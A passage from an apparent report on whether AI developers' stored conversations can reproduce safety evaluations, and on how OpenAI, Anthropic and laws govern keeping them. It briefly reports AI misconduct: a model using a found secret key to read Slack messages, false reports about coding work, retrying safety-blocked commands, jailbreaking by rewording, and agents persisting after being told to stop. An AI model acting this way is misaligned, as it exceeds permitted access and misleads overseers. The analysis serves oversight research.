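Refusals complicate even the developer's own tests. In a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%. OpenAI's threshold for concern is 80%, the score that experts reached by consensus. But Astra refused or only partly answered some questions, and counting all of those as correct raises its score to 90%. The difference is 16 questions, and neither score shows how many of them Astra could have answered. A researcher with ordinary records would face the same uncertainty and also wouldn't know how many relevant questions people had asked.

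OpenAI also runs some of its most sensitive biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual refusals. This version scored slightly higher than the released model on one test and slightly lower on another, so the two differ in more than how often they refuse. Customers don't use the helpful-only version, so their records contain nothing about it.

The effect of safeguards is clearest in cybersecurity. OpenAI measured how often Astra would complete requests for a proof of concept, a demonstration that attackers could exploit a software flaw. With ordinary access, it completed 2.4% of them. Under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security staff, it completed 92%. A researcher who saw only ordinary users' records would conclude that Astra could hardly do this work. Daybreak Blue customers' records would give a better idea of its ability, if the researcher could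 tell which customers had that access.

Sometimes the product name shows which configuration of a model a customer used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If a customer's record shows Fable failing at one of these tasks, the safeguards may be the only reason, so the failure reveals little about what the underlying model can do.

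Records also usually lack the correct answers. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model predicts laboratory measurements that academic researchers had made but not published, and the company scores the predictions against those measurements. Customers who ask similar questions generally don't know the answer, so nobody can score the predictions in their records until someone does the experiment.

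Deployment records can prove that a model has a capability if they show the model using it, but they can't prove that the capability is absent. OpenAI describes even its own tests as a lower bound on capability, because better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more. Ordinary use gives a still weaker lower bound, since few customers try to find the model's limits and safeguards stop many of those who do.

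### Novices, and harm outside the conversation

A capable model is more dangerous if it helps people do harm they could not otherwise do. In an uplift study, researchers test this by giving novices a practical task, letting only some of them use a model, and comparing how well the two groups do. OpenAI lists earlier laboratory studies of this kind among its evidence on biological risk, and says further studies might change its conclusion that Astra should count as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

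Uplift studies are the AI evaluations most like clinical trials, and ordinary records are poorly suited to reproducing them. An AI company's records cover only people who used the model, so they offer no comparison group. Medical researchers with a single-arm trial can look for untreated patients in insurance claims, but an AI company has no equivalent source on people who attempted the same task unaided. The records also don't reliably show who is a novice. An expert may ask a basic question to check a detail, and a user may falsely claim to be a professor.

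The largest gap in the records is the outcome, because it occurs at the laboratory bench and not in the conversation. A conversation may end with correct instructions that the user never tried, or tried and got wrong. Many other harms leave the same gap. If a model writes a fraudulent letter, the record contains the letter but not whether anyone sent it or lost money. An evaluation of disallowed content avoids this problem by counting the letter itself as the failure. That is reasonable for a developer that wants to prevent such letters, but the resulting rate of disallowed responses doesn't measure how many people were harmed.

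Missing context can also make harmless behaviour look harmful. When OpenAI tested Astra on past coding tasks from its staff, one user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. The company's monitor flagged this as serious misbehaviour because nothing in the conversation explicitly permitted it. In a real case, the employee might have had a manager's permission that the conversation didn't mention. Linking records from different sources could settle some such cases, much as medical researchers link hospital records to insurance claims. For example, a developer could compare an agent's records with its customers' incident reports.

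### Unreleased models and unapproved drugs

When a developer decides whether to release a new model, the model has no customers yet, so, like an unapproved drug, it has no ordinary records. Any customer records the developer has are from older models.

The comparison is imperfect because developers use their own models before release. OpenAI's staff worked with Astra, at first under restrictions, and the company monitored all of the model's tool use, which produced real records of an unreleased model. But these records show engineers doing the company's work, and OpenAI cautions that internal use differs from external use. A model that behaves well for colleagues who write careful instructions may behave differently with the public.

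Records of the released version accumulate soon after release, but some tests use versions that customers never get. The helpful-only version is one, and the copies that outside testers receive may be others. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested several pre-release versions. If a test version differs from the released model, ordinary records will never include it.

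A new product can also lack records even when its model has them from earlier use. In late September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, agents based on Astra that work continuously and take on one task after another. In one test, a dot had to work out what it was allowed to do as its tasks changed. When the number of tasks between the first and the last rose from five to ten, the share of samples with moderate violations rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. Records of Astra answering single questions in a chat window would not have shown this pattern. Similarly, Williams and colleagues note that their method may miss risks from a new model's added abilities if the old conversations never involve those abilities.

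### Twelve evaluations from one system card

The following count applies the four tests to twelve evaluations hand-picked for variety from the Astra system card. It is an illustration, not a published census. None of the AI studies discussed so far counted evaluations this way.

An evaluation passes if it meets all four of these rules, applied in order:

1. The reported result comes from the model that ordinary customers use.
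2. The situation arises in ordinary use without anyone staging it.
3. The test used the same system prompt, tools and safeguards as the developer's own products. If OpenAI mentions no difference, the evaluation gets the benefit of the doubt.
4. A grader could decide the outcome from the complete stored conversation, including tool calls and chain of thought, with the help of public sources if necessary.

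| Evaluation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Responses suited to users under 18 | Passes | Based on real conversations, with the protections for teenagers on |
| Factual errors in conversations that users had flagged | Passes | Uses real conversations, and a grader can check the facts |
| Malicious instructions hidden in outside content | Passes | Agents read strangers' web pages and emails in ordinary use |
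| Disallowed content in difficult conversations | Fails on conditions | Safeguards off |
| False reports about coding work | Fails on conditions | Standard developer prompt missing |
| Failure to admit that the search tool is missing | Fails on conditions | Standard developer prompt missing |
| Retrying a command that a safety reviewer has blocked | Fails on conditions | Safeguards off |
| Unauthorised actions in workplace software | Fails on outcome | Only the designers know who was entitled to what |
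| Decoy flag in a hacking test | Fails on situation | Staged |
| Message board with improper instructions | Fails on situation | Staged |
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in a browser | Fails on situation | Experts set up a long autonomous attack |
| Predicting unpublished laboratory results on coronaviruses | Fails on model | Reported score comes from the helpful-only version |

Several of these verdicts are open to dispute. In the workplace test, OpenAI gave the agent ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. A stored tool call would show that an agent had shared a file, but perhaps not that it was the wrong file or that the recipient had no right to it. Another judge might decide that the conversation usually makes this clear and pass the evaluation. The browser test is a clearer case, because few customers would attempt anything like it. Astra worked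 for 29 hours before its first success, against a version that lacked some protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. The safeguards also restrict large-scale searches for software flaws by anyone outside the programme for vetted users.

| Requirement, applied in this order | Evaluations left | Left if prompts and safeguards may differ |
|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 12 | 12 |
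| Model that customers use | 11 | 11 |
| Situation arises in ordinary use | 8 | 8 |
| Same conditions as in the products | 4 | 8 |
| Outcome can be judged from the record | 3 | 7 |

Three of the twelve evaluations pass under the stated rules, and seven pass if a test may differ from ordinary use in its system prompt and safeguards. A percentage would be meaningless because the choice of evaluations largely determined the result. The card contains many more tests of biological and hacking ability, and including them all would have lowered the share considerably.

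Ignoring a difference in test conditions can cause a small error for one model and a large one for another. OpenAI ran the workplace test with and without a policy that tells the agent when to ask the user for confirmation. For Astra, the policy reduced the overall rate of unintended outcomes from 3.4% to 3.0%. For its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, that rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. A researcher would have to run the test both ways to know how much the policy matters for a given model.

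The three evaluations that pass all used unusually difficult cases, but the rules don't require a researcher to find equally difficult ones in the records. If they did, probably none of the twelve evaluations would pass. For the test of factual errors, OpenAI used conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. Conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by Astra would not be equivalent, because Astra would appear to be wrong nearly every time. The test for users under 18 uses some of the most challenging examples from real use, and in the third test an automated attacker wrote the hidden instructions.

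## What AI developers keep, and for how long

The count of twelve evaluations depends on OpenAI still having every conversation in full. OpenAI keeps much of its API traffic for only about a month. In late November 2026, the retention periods OpenAI and Anthropic published for customer data ranged from zero to seven years, depending mainly on the product and whether a safety filter had flagged the conversation.

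### OpenAI's API

OpenAI stores two kinds of data from businesses that use its API, abuse monitoring logs and application state. The logs help OpenAI enforce its usage policies, and may contain prompts, responses and the output of automatic classifiers. By default OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Application state is the data a feature must store to work. How long OpenAI keeps it depends on the API endpoint, the address to which a customer's program sends requests.

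| Part of OpenAI's API | How long application state lasts by default |
|---|---|
| Chat Completions | Not stored, with brief exceptions such as one hour for audio |
| Responses | At least 30 days |
| Conversations, Agents and Batches | Until the customer deletes it |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or an expiry date passes |
| Evals | Until the customer deletes it |
| Hosted containers | Until the container expires or the customer deletes it |

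Customers use the Evals endpoint to run their own tests of a model. A business that tests its agent there may still have the stored test a year later, long after the ordinary conversations it could have compared with the test are gone.

A hosted container is a temporary computer on which an agent can run code. Its files are part of the tool state, and OpenAI deletes them when the container expires, which can happen while the conversation is still stored. If the agent sends data to an outside service, such as a payment company, that service's retention rules apply to the data.

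Businesses can apply to OpenAI for zero data retention (ZDR). For approved customers, OpenAI leaves prompts and outputs out of its abuse logs and does not store responses, even if a request is set to store them. But ZDR has several exceptions. It does not cover the Conversations and Agents endpoints, so a customer who uses them can still leave a transcript with OpenAI. OpenAI also keeps any image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

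OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a customer for a particular model, after written notice. It then keeps either the customer's content in encrypted logs that staff cannot normally read or, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, flagged content that staff may read.

### Anthropic's periods, and the conversations that last longest

Anthropic describes its retention periods in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* for businesses, *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *API and data retention* for developers.

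| Data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| API prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days |
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Consumer chats, if the user allows training on them | Up to 5 years, in de-identified form |
| Flagged chats | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores of flagged chats | Up to 7 years |
| Feedback, with the data attached to it | 5 years |
| Files from code containers | Up to 30 days |
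| Transcripts from Managed Agents, which run on Anthropic's systems | Until the customer deletes them |

Anthropic gives slightly different accounts of how long it keeps ordinary API traffic. It tells businesses that it deletes prompts and outputs within 30 days, but tells developers that it does not retain them by default, except for its most capable models. The difference matters when looking for a conversation from last week, but by either account an unflagged conversation should be gone after a month.

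The conversations that developers keep longest are not a representative sample. People who allow training may differ from people who refuse, and many people send feedback because something went wrong. Flagged chats are the most misleading. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations involve misuse, and that a filter catches 800 of them but also flags 5,000 harmless ones. Someone who had only the flagged chats would find misuse in 800 out of 5,800, or 14%, although the true rate is 0.1%. To correct the figure, they would need to know the total number of conversations and how many cases of misuse the filter missed.

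After two years, an AI developer may have only the safety scores left from a flagged chat. The scores would show that the filter had flagged something, but nobody could regrade the chat if the filter later turned out to be faulty.

Retention periods also limit what anyone can learn about a retired model. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms at the end of November, so the last ordinary API conversations with it should be deleted by the end of December. Flagged conversations may last until late 2028. Anthropic has promised to keep the model's weights, so it could still rerun an old test in 2030, but it would have few records of how businesses had used the model.

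Business customers can arrange for longer records. According to Anthropic's *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*, they can choose how long to keep chats and projects, with a minimum of 30 days. They can also access their employees' conversations by switching on the Compliance API. By default, Anthropic then stores transcripts of sessions on employees' own computers, including coding sessions, for six years. Anthropic's *Visibility* notes that these transcripts exist only for periods when the Compliance API was on, so a business that turns it on after an incident will not recover the sessions that led up to the incident.

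Under ZDR, Anthropic does not store prompts or outputs once it has returned a response, unless its safety systems flag a conversation, which it may then keep for up to two years. ZDR customers can also still use API features that need storage. When an agent runs code in Anthropic's containers, data stays there for up to 30 days, and Anthropic keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them.

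### Models that other companies run

Sometimes a developer has no record because another company runs its model. Google, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude on its cloud service in two versions. Anthropic manages one of them under its own retention rules. Google manages the other and processes the data, so customers have to consult Google's rules, according to Anthropic. Amazon has the same role when customers use Claude through Bedrock. A study based on Anthropic's files could therefore miss many of the businesses that use its models.

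Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually receive even less. Qwen3.5-9B, the Alibaba model in the negotiation test described earlier, is one of these. If a hospital runs it on its own computers, Alibaba receives none of the prompts, and any record stays with the hospital. Anyone who has saved the weights can rerun a test on Qwen indefinitely, but Alibaba cannot emulate the test from the conversations of people who run the model themselves.

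### The dispute over zero retention

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. The first were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the company added version 5.1 of both on 31 August and version 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic already stored most customers' data, so the rule mainly affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which had to turn on retention to use the new models.

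Anthropic's reason was that some misuse can be detected only by examining many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, where an attacker slightly rewords a forbidden request hundreds of times until the model complies. A filter that checks each prompt separately and keeps no record cannot detect this pattern. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a more elaborate case from a threat report that Anthropic published in September. In an operation against about 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

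The rule was meant to make the model safer to deploy, but it also discouraged businesses from using it and an outside evaluator from testing it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of reasoning, chose not to run its verified tests on the model because they use private questions, which Anthropic would have stored for a month.

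Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

OpenAI, by contrast, said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) that it would continue to offer ZDR for its most advanced models. It agreed with Anthropic about the danger. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told Axios that somebody might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. OpenAI added that an agent might keep acting after being told to stop, which a check of single interactions could miss.

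OpenAI responded with a system called Private Safety Processing. Under ZDR, prompts and responses stay in storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI's software looks for patterns across them. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives only a limited signal about the type of activity. The customer can investigate using its own records and can share them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal. OpenAI also announced a version in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer has.

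The next day, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm reports that Anthropic was planning something similar, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. Anthropic announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, while Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of it for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR. Anthropic later extended this exemption to Fable 5.2.

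*Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that EFS opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. When the system finds a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses, for the customer's security team. The team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Pogorelec adds that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read the conversations, and that nobody uses them to train models or classifiers. Where Amazon or Google hosts and manages Claude itself, that company operates the safeguards.

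In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said the two companies differed over evidence. In his view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the developer to hold the alert. His remarks appear in a Chinese trade report, CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). By the end of November, EFS had brought Anthropic close to OpenAI's position, at least for customers who qualified. Customers without EFS or an exemption still had to let Anthropic, or the cloud company hosting the model, keep their Fable conversations for 30 days.

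### Whether the developer needs to hold the data

Customers had several objections to leaving records with a developer. Many banks, hospitals and law firms work under rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Some told Anthropic, when it consulted them, that they also have to notify all their own customers and revise contracts whenever another company begins to store their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that attackers can steal any data on a server and courts can demand it, so a promise not to train on data offers less protection than not storing it.

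The same article also criticised the newer systems because the developer's software still has to read the conversations to scan them, even if no employee can. It also pointed out that neither company had disclosed its criteria for calling something unsafe, published an independent audit, or explained in any detail how its system worked. OpenAI has since produced a technical paper on Private Safety Processing, which its API documentation refers to.

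The safety argument shows that somebody must store some data for several days if a system is to notice patterns over that period. But it does not show that the developer must store it, and EFS suggests that Anthropic itself came to accept that it need not do so for many customers. The argument also justifies storage only for as long as the monitoring needs it. An evaluator checking a year-old claim about a model needs much older records than a system looking for attacks in progress.

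Customer-held storage may preserve more conversations for such an evaluator, because businesses that previously had ZDR now store them for monitoring. But the conversations are spread over many companies' cloud accounts, so even the developer would need each customer's permission to calculate an overall rate of misbehaviour. The customers most willing to agree might not be typical.

It is also unclear how long customers must store the data under EFS. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* predicted that the 30-day requirement would remain and only the storage location would change. The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models* reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. Both could be true if 30 days is a minimum.

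### One refund after 1, 31 and 400 days

Suppose a shop runs its refund agent through OpenAI's Responses endpoint. A customer asks for $80 back. The agent runs a short program in a hosted container to check the order, tells an outside payment company to send the money, and writes a confirmation. The table shows what happens to the prompts and outputs from this task under OpenAI's terms, assuming no filter flags them and no law requires anyone to keep them longer.

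| | Default terms | ZDR | ZDR with customer-held storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | OpenAI has them in its abuse log and as a stored response | OpenAI has no copy | The shop has them in its own cloud storage |
| Day 31 | The log has expired, and the stored response may have expired too | OpenAI has no copy | The shop has them if it keeps data for more than 30 days |
| Day 400 | OpenAI probably has no copy | OpenAI has no copy | The shop has them only if it keeps data for more than a year |

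In all three cases, the container's files last only until the container expires, and the payment company keeps its record of the $80 for as long as its own rules specify. That record could show where the money went, but not what the agent had read before it decided to pay.

If the customer was an impostor, a shop that notices the fraud within a week can still ask OpenAI for help under the default terms, but if it first notices in its quarterly accounts, on day 80, the abuse log will have expired.

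If the shop had built the agent on the Conversations endpoint, OpenAI would still have the transcript on day 400 unless somebody had deleted it, possibly even under ZDR. The shop's programmers probably chose the endpoint they used for convenience, without thinking about a future investigation.

If the task ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 under the standard terms, Anthropic would have the prompts and outputs on day 1 and nothing on day 31. If a safety system had flagged the conversation, Anthropic could still have it on day 400, along with the scores, but an ordinary refund to a polite impostor might never trigger a flag. With EFS, the conversation would be in the shop's own cloud account.

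The shop can also save the agent's messages itself, even under ZDR, which restricts only what the developer stores. Gogia told CBINEWS that zero retention had moved the burden of keeping evidence rather than removed it, and that Private Safety Processing was not a forensic record and OpenAI had not claimed it was. On day 400, investigators would therefore do best to start with the shop. If it kept no logs, they might find only a record of the payment.

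### Permission to use what remains

A company that stores conversations to detect abuse may not be free to use them for research. OpenAI says that its API logs are necessary for enforcing its policies and reducing harmful uses of AI, and that it does not use API data to train or improve its models unless the customer agrees. Suppose OpenAI wanted to replay the shop's conversations through a new model to see how often the model pays impostors. The test would help reduce harm, but it would also help OpenAI improve the model, so the stated purpose of the logs does not settle whether OpenAI may run the test.

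Anthropic's wording has become broader. In June, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* said that the company retained the data "for trust and safety purposes". The later version, for Covered Models, says that retention supports "our safety work", which could plausibly include testing a model. But the reasons Anthropic gives all concern detecting misuse, and by default no employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain circumstances, such as after an automatic flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. These rules do not obviously allow a researcher to grade 10,000 ordinary refund conversations.

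EFS is stricter, because only automated safety monitoring can process the content on the provider's side. Anthropic could not simply apply a new grader for a research project, even though its software already scans the same conversations for attacks.

Anthropic says it may anonymise a business's data for research or statistics only if the contract permits. For consumers, it reserves the right to anonymise or de-identify personal data for these purposes and to keep it for longer. Consumer chats, which are the records that may be kept for five years, are therefore likely to be the easiest to study. But they are much less useful for checking an evaluation like the refund test, because a shop would run such an agent from a business account.

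## What the law requires to be kept or deleted

OpenAI and Anthropic set most of their retention periods themselves, because few laws require AI companies to keep customers' conversations. A law can require companies to keep records of tests, which are needed to rerun or regrade them, or records of use, which are needed for emulation and replay. Laws written for the most advanced models deal mainly with tests, and mostly require descriptions and summaries of them. Laws that require deletion apply mainly to records of use, because real conversations often contain personal data and tests with invented customers usually do not.

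### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* sets out this requirement. The logs must help people recognise when a system may present a risk and monitor how it works after it goes on sale. For most systems, Article 12 does not list what a log must contain. A log of times, software versions and error codes might satisfy it, but nobody could replay a conversation from such a log.

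The company that provides the system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. If a bank runs a credit-scoring system on its own computers, the bank will probably hold the logs and the provider may have none. Under Article 19, other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can override the provider's six-month minimum.

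Providers must keep test records much longer. Article 18 requires them to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, as the software vendor Flux Point Studios notes in a guide to the Act. Annex IV includes test logs and signed, dated test reports in that documentation. An inspector in 2037 could still check how a company tested a hiring tool that went on sale in 2028, even if the company had deleted most of the tool's usage logs.

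None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Neither group would normally include a shop's refund agent or most of the conversations that OpenAI and Anthropic store.

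### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required their developers to keep technical documentation that covers the testing process and results, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the documentation must also describe the evaluation criteria, metrics and any adversarial testing.

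The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories promise to keep a detailed description of their safety evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They also send the AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks.

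Five samples can show an official what a test looked like and whether the grader's verdicts were sensible, but they are far too few to check how often something happens. If a model misbehaves in 3% of attempts, five random samples have an 86% chance of containing no misbehaviour. The Code does not require signatories to keep the other transcripts, so a developer could comply fully and still be unable to regrade its evaluation in 2030.

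The Code's provisions on records of use mainly concern serious incidents. Signatories keep the data they gather about these incidents for at least five years. The Code sets no minimum period for keeping ordinary conversations.

### New York's replication clause

As first passed, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) would have required large developers to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". They would have had to keep this information for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

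The clause applied only "as and when reasonably possible", and it did not require developers to keep the model's weights, which anyone rerunning the tests would also need. It also gave third parties no right to see the records. The bill gave the state's attorney general a right to request the developer's safety protocol, but not the test records.

The clause is no longer in the law. The governor signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one, also called the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new article requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, but does not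 impose a general duty to keep the underlying test records.

The remaining rule covers only redactions. If a developer removes something from a document before publishing it, for example to protect a trade secret, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. Suppose a developer reports that a model scored 63% on 60 laboratory questions. It must keep the questions if they were in an appendix that it blacked out, but it can delete them the next day if the report never contained them.

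California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, has been in force since January 2026 and works in much the same way, with published summaries and the same five-year rule for redacted information. New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

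Both laws cover only catastrophic risk. In New York, this means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An evaluation of whether an agent gives refunds to impostors would normally be outside their scope.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, and New York requires the report within 72 hours. The report needs little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short, plain description, so it does not have to include the model's prompts, outputs or tool calls. An incident can be a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens during an evaluation designed to elicit such deception. A developer therefore has to know whether an episode was a test or real use, but no clause sets a period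 for keeping the evidence.

The New York office that will administer the law may consider further reporting or publication requirements, and could conceivably use this power to bring back something like the replication clause. Developers can also bind themselves through the framework each must publish on how it manages catastrophic risk. The state can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, so a promise in it to keep all test transcripts for five years would be enforceable.

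### Annual audits in Illinois

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large if that is later. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

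The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor has a right to see records that exist, but the Act does not list any test records the developer must keep for the audit, and it does not mention users' conversations.

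The audit also has a different purpose from a rerun, because the auditor has to judge whether the developer complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, summaries and truthful statements. Checking a summary for accuracy might well involve reading test transcripts, but the Act does not require the auditor to repeat any test. A developer that followed its procedures could pass even if a rerun would have given a different rate of misbehaviour.

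The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. New York's original bill set the same period for records of the tests.

### Duties to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person. Chatbot conversations can easily include someone's name, illness or employer. A company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and may keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). People can also ask a company to erase their data, although this right has exceptions.

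The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. A company that stores conversations to detect abuse can probably justify keeping them for 30 days, and longer for those its filters flag. Keeping everything for five years in case an auditor wants it would be harder to justify. The regulation allows longer storage for scientific research and statistics with suitable safeguards, and a company can refuse an erasure request if erasing the data would seriously impair such research. A company could therefore keep a research archive, but it would have to plan the archive for that purpose and find a legal basis for it.

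The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, but conversations are hard to anonymise because a person may be recognisable from the story they tell, even without a name. For example, someone might describe a rare disease, a small village and a dispute with the only doctor there.

These rules hardly affect the refund test, because its 200 impostors are invented and no real person can ask for their data to be erased. They matter much more for evaluations built from real conversations, including replays. If users get 50 conversations deleted from a test set of 1,000, nobody can rerun exactly the same test. The deleted conversations may also have been unusually sensitive, so the remaining 950 could be easier for the model.

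### The preservation order against OpenAI

Duties to keep and to delete data conflicted in a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI, and wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (quoted on Willison's blog).

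The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and the API for customers without zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days. When asked whether the order also violated the GDPR, the company replied that it had to follow the law but that the demand did not meet its privacy standards. The GDPR's exception to erasure for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member-state law, not an American court order, although a separate exception for legal claims might have applied.

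OpenAI's general duty to preserve data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to continue preserving output from accounts associated with 89 website domains that the publishers had named.

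OpenAI later had to hand over a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from an earlier period, December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The publishers had asked for 120 million. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs in the ordinary course of business, so the sample was at most about one in a thousand. On 5 January 2026, the district court upheld the orders to produce the sample.

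In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as recently discovered. In July, News Plaintiffs (2026) moved for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had mischaracterised its stores of searchable, de-identified logs and so forced the plaintiffs to accept the sample of 20 million.

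The litigation led OpenAI to preserve a huge number of conversations, but researchers can't use them as a general archive. Only a small legal and security team at OpenAI can open the data it set aside in 2025, and only to meet legal obligations, so the company's safety researchers could not replay it through a new model. The data would also be an unusual sample, because the order applied only to output that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted, which includes chats that users deleted but not those they saved.

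The 20 million chats have roughly the opposite bias, since they presumably lack chats that users deleted before OpenAI drew the sample. They are a better guide to ordinary consumer use, but the court allowed their release only under a protective order, for "attorneys' eyes only", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. They contain no API traffic and end about nine months before GPT-5 was released, so they can't show how GPT-5 or any later model behaved.

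### What an auditor could expect in 2028

Suppose a large American developer releases a model in June 2027 and reports that it rarely helps with cyberattacks. An audit under the Illinois law begins in June 2028. The table shows which records the developer should still have if it follows the law and has signed the EU's Code.

| Record | Must the developer still have it? |
|---|---|
| Published report, with anything it redacted | Yes, for five years |
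| Detailed description of the evaluation and its results | Yes, for ten years under the Code |
| Random samples from the evaluation | At least five, in its report to the AI Office |
| All test transcripts, the test items and the grader | No specific duty |
| The model's weights | No specific duty |
| Ordinary conversations from 2027 | No general duty, and the GDPR may require deletion |

The auditor could probably work out how the developer ran the test and compare the published summary with the fuller description written for the EU. The auditor could regrade the test only if the developer had chosen to keep the transcripts. Deleting them a week after publication would not clearly have broken any of these laws. The auditor could still criticise the deletion, because the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in the audit report.

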